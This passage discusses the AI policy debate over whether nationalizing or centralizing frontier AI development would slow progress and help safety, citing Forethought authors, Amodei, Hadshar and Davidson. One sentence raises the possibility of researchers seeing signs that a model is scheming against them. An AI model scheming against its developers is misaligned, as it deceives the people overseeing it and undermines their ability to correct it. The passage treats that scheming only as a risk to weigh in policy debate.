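Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may count a six-month halt in favor of nationalization, even if they accept the same estimate of the delay. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have supported some kind of slowdown after a series of worrying incidents, but neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seems willing.

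In reply to Wentworth, one of the two Forethought authors accepted that slower progress could count in favor of centralization, but didn't want bureaucracy that slows everything down and makes the project less competent, since reducing the risks also takes competent work. Another reader thought a single project could more easily stop to investigate if its researchers saw signs that a model was scheming against them.

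Amodei has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. On that view, a takeover gives them more time for safety only if it widens their lead over China. Even then, the government might not use the time. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer. Hadshar and Davidson also worry that pausing would be politically harder for a project created to beat China. A takeover could therefore interrupt work for a long time at the start, while lawyers argued and staff waited for clearances, without leading to a pause later, when the models would be more dangerous.
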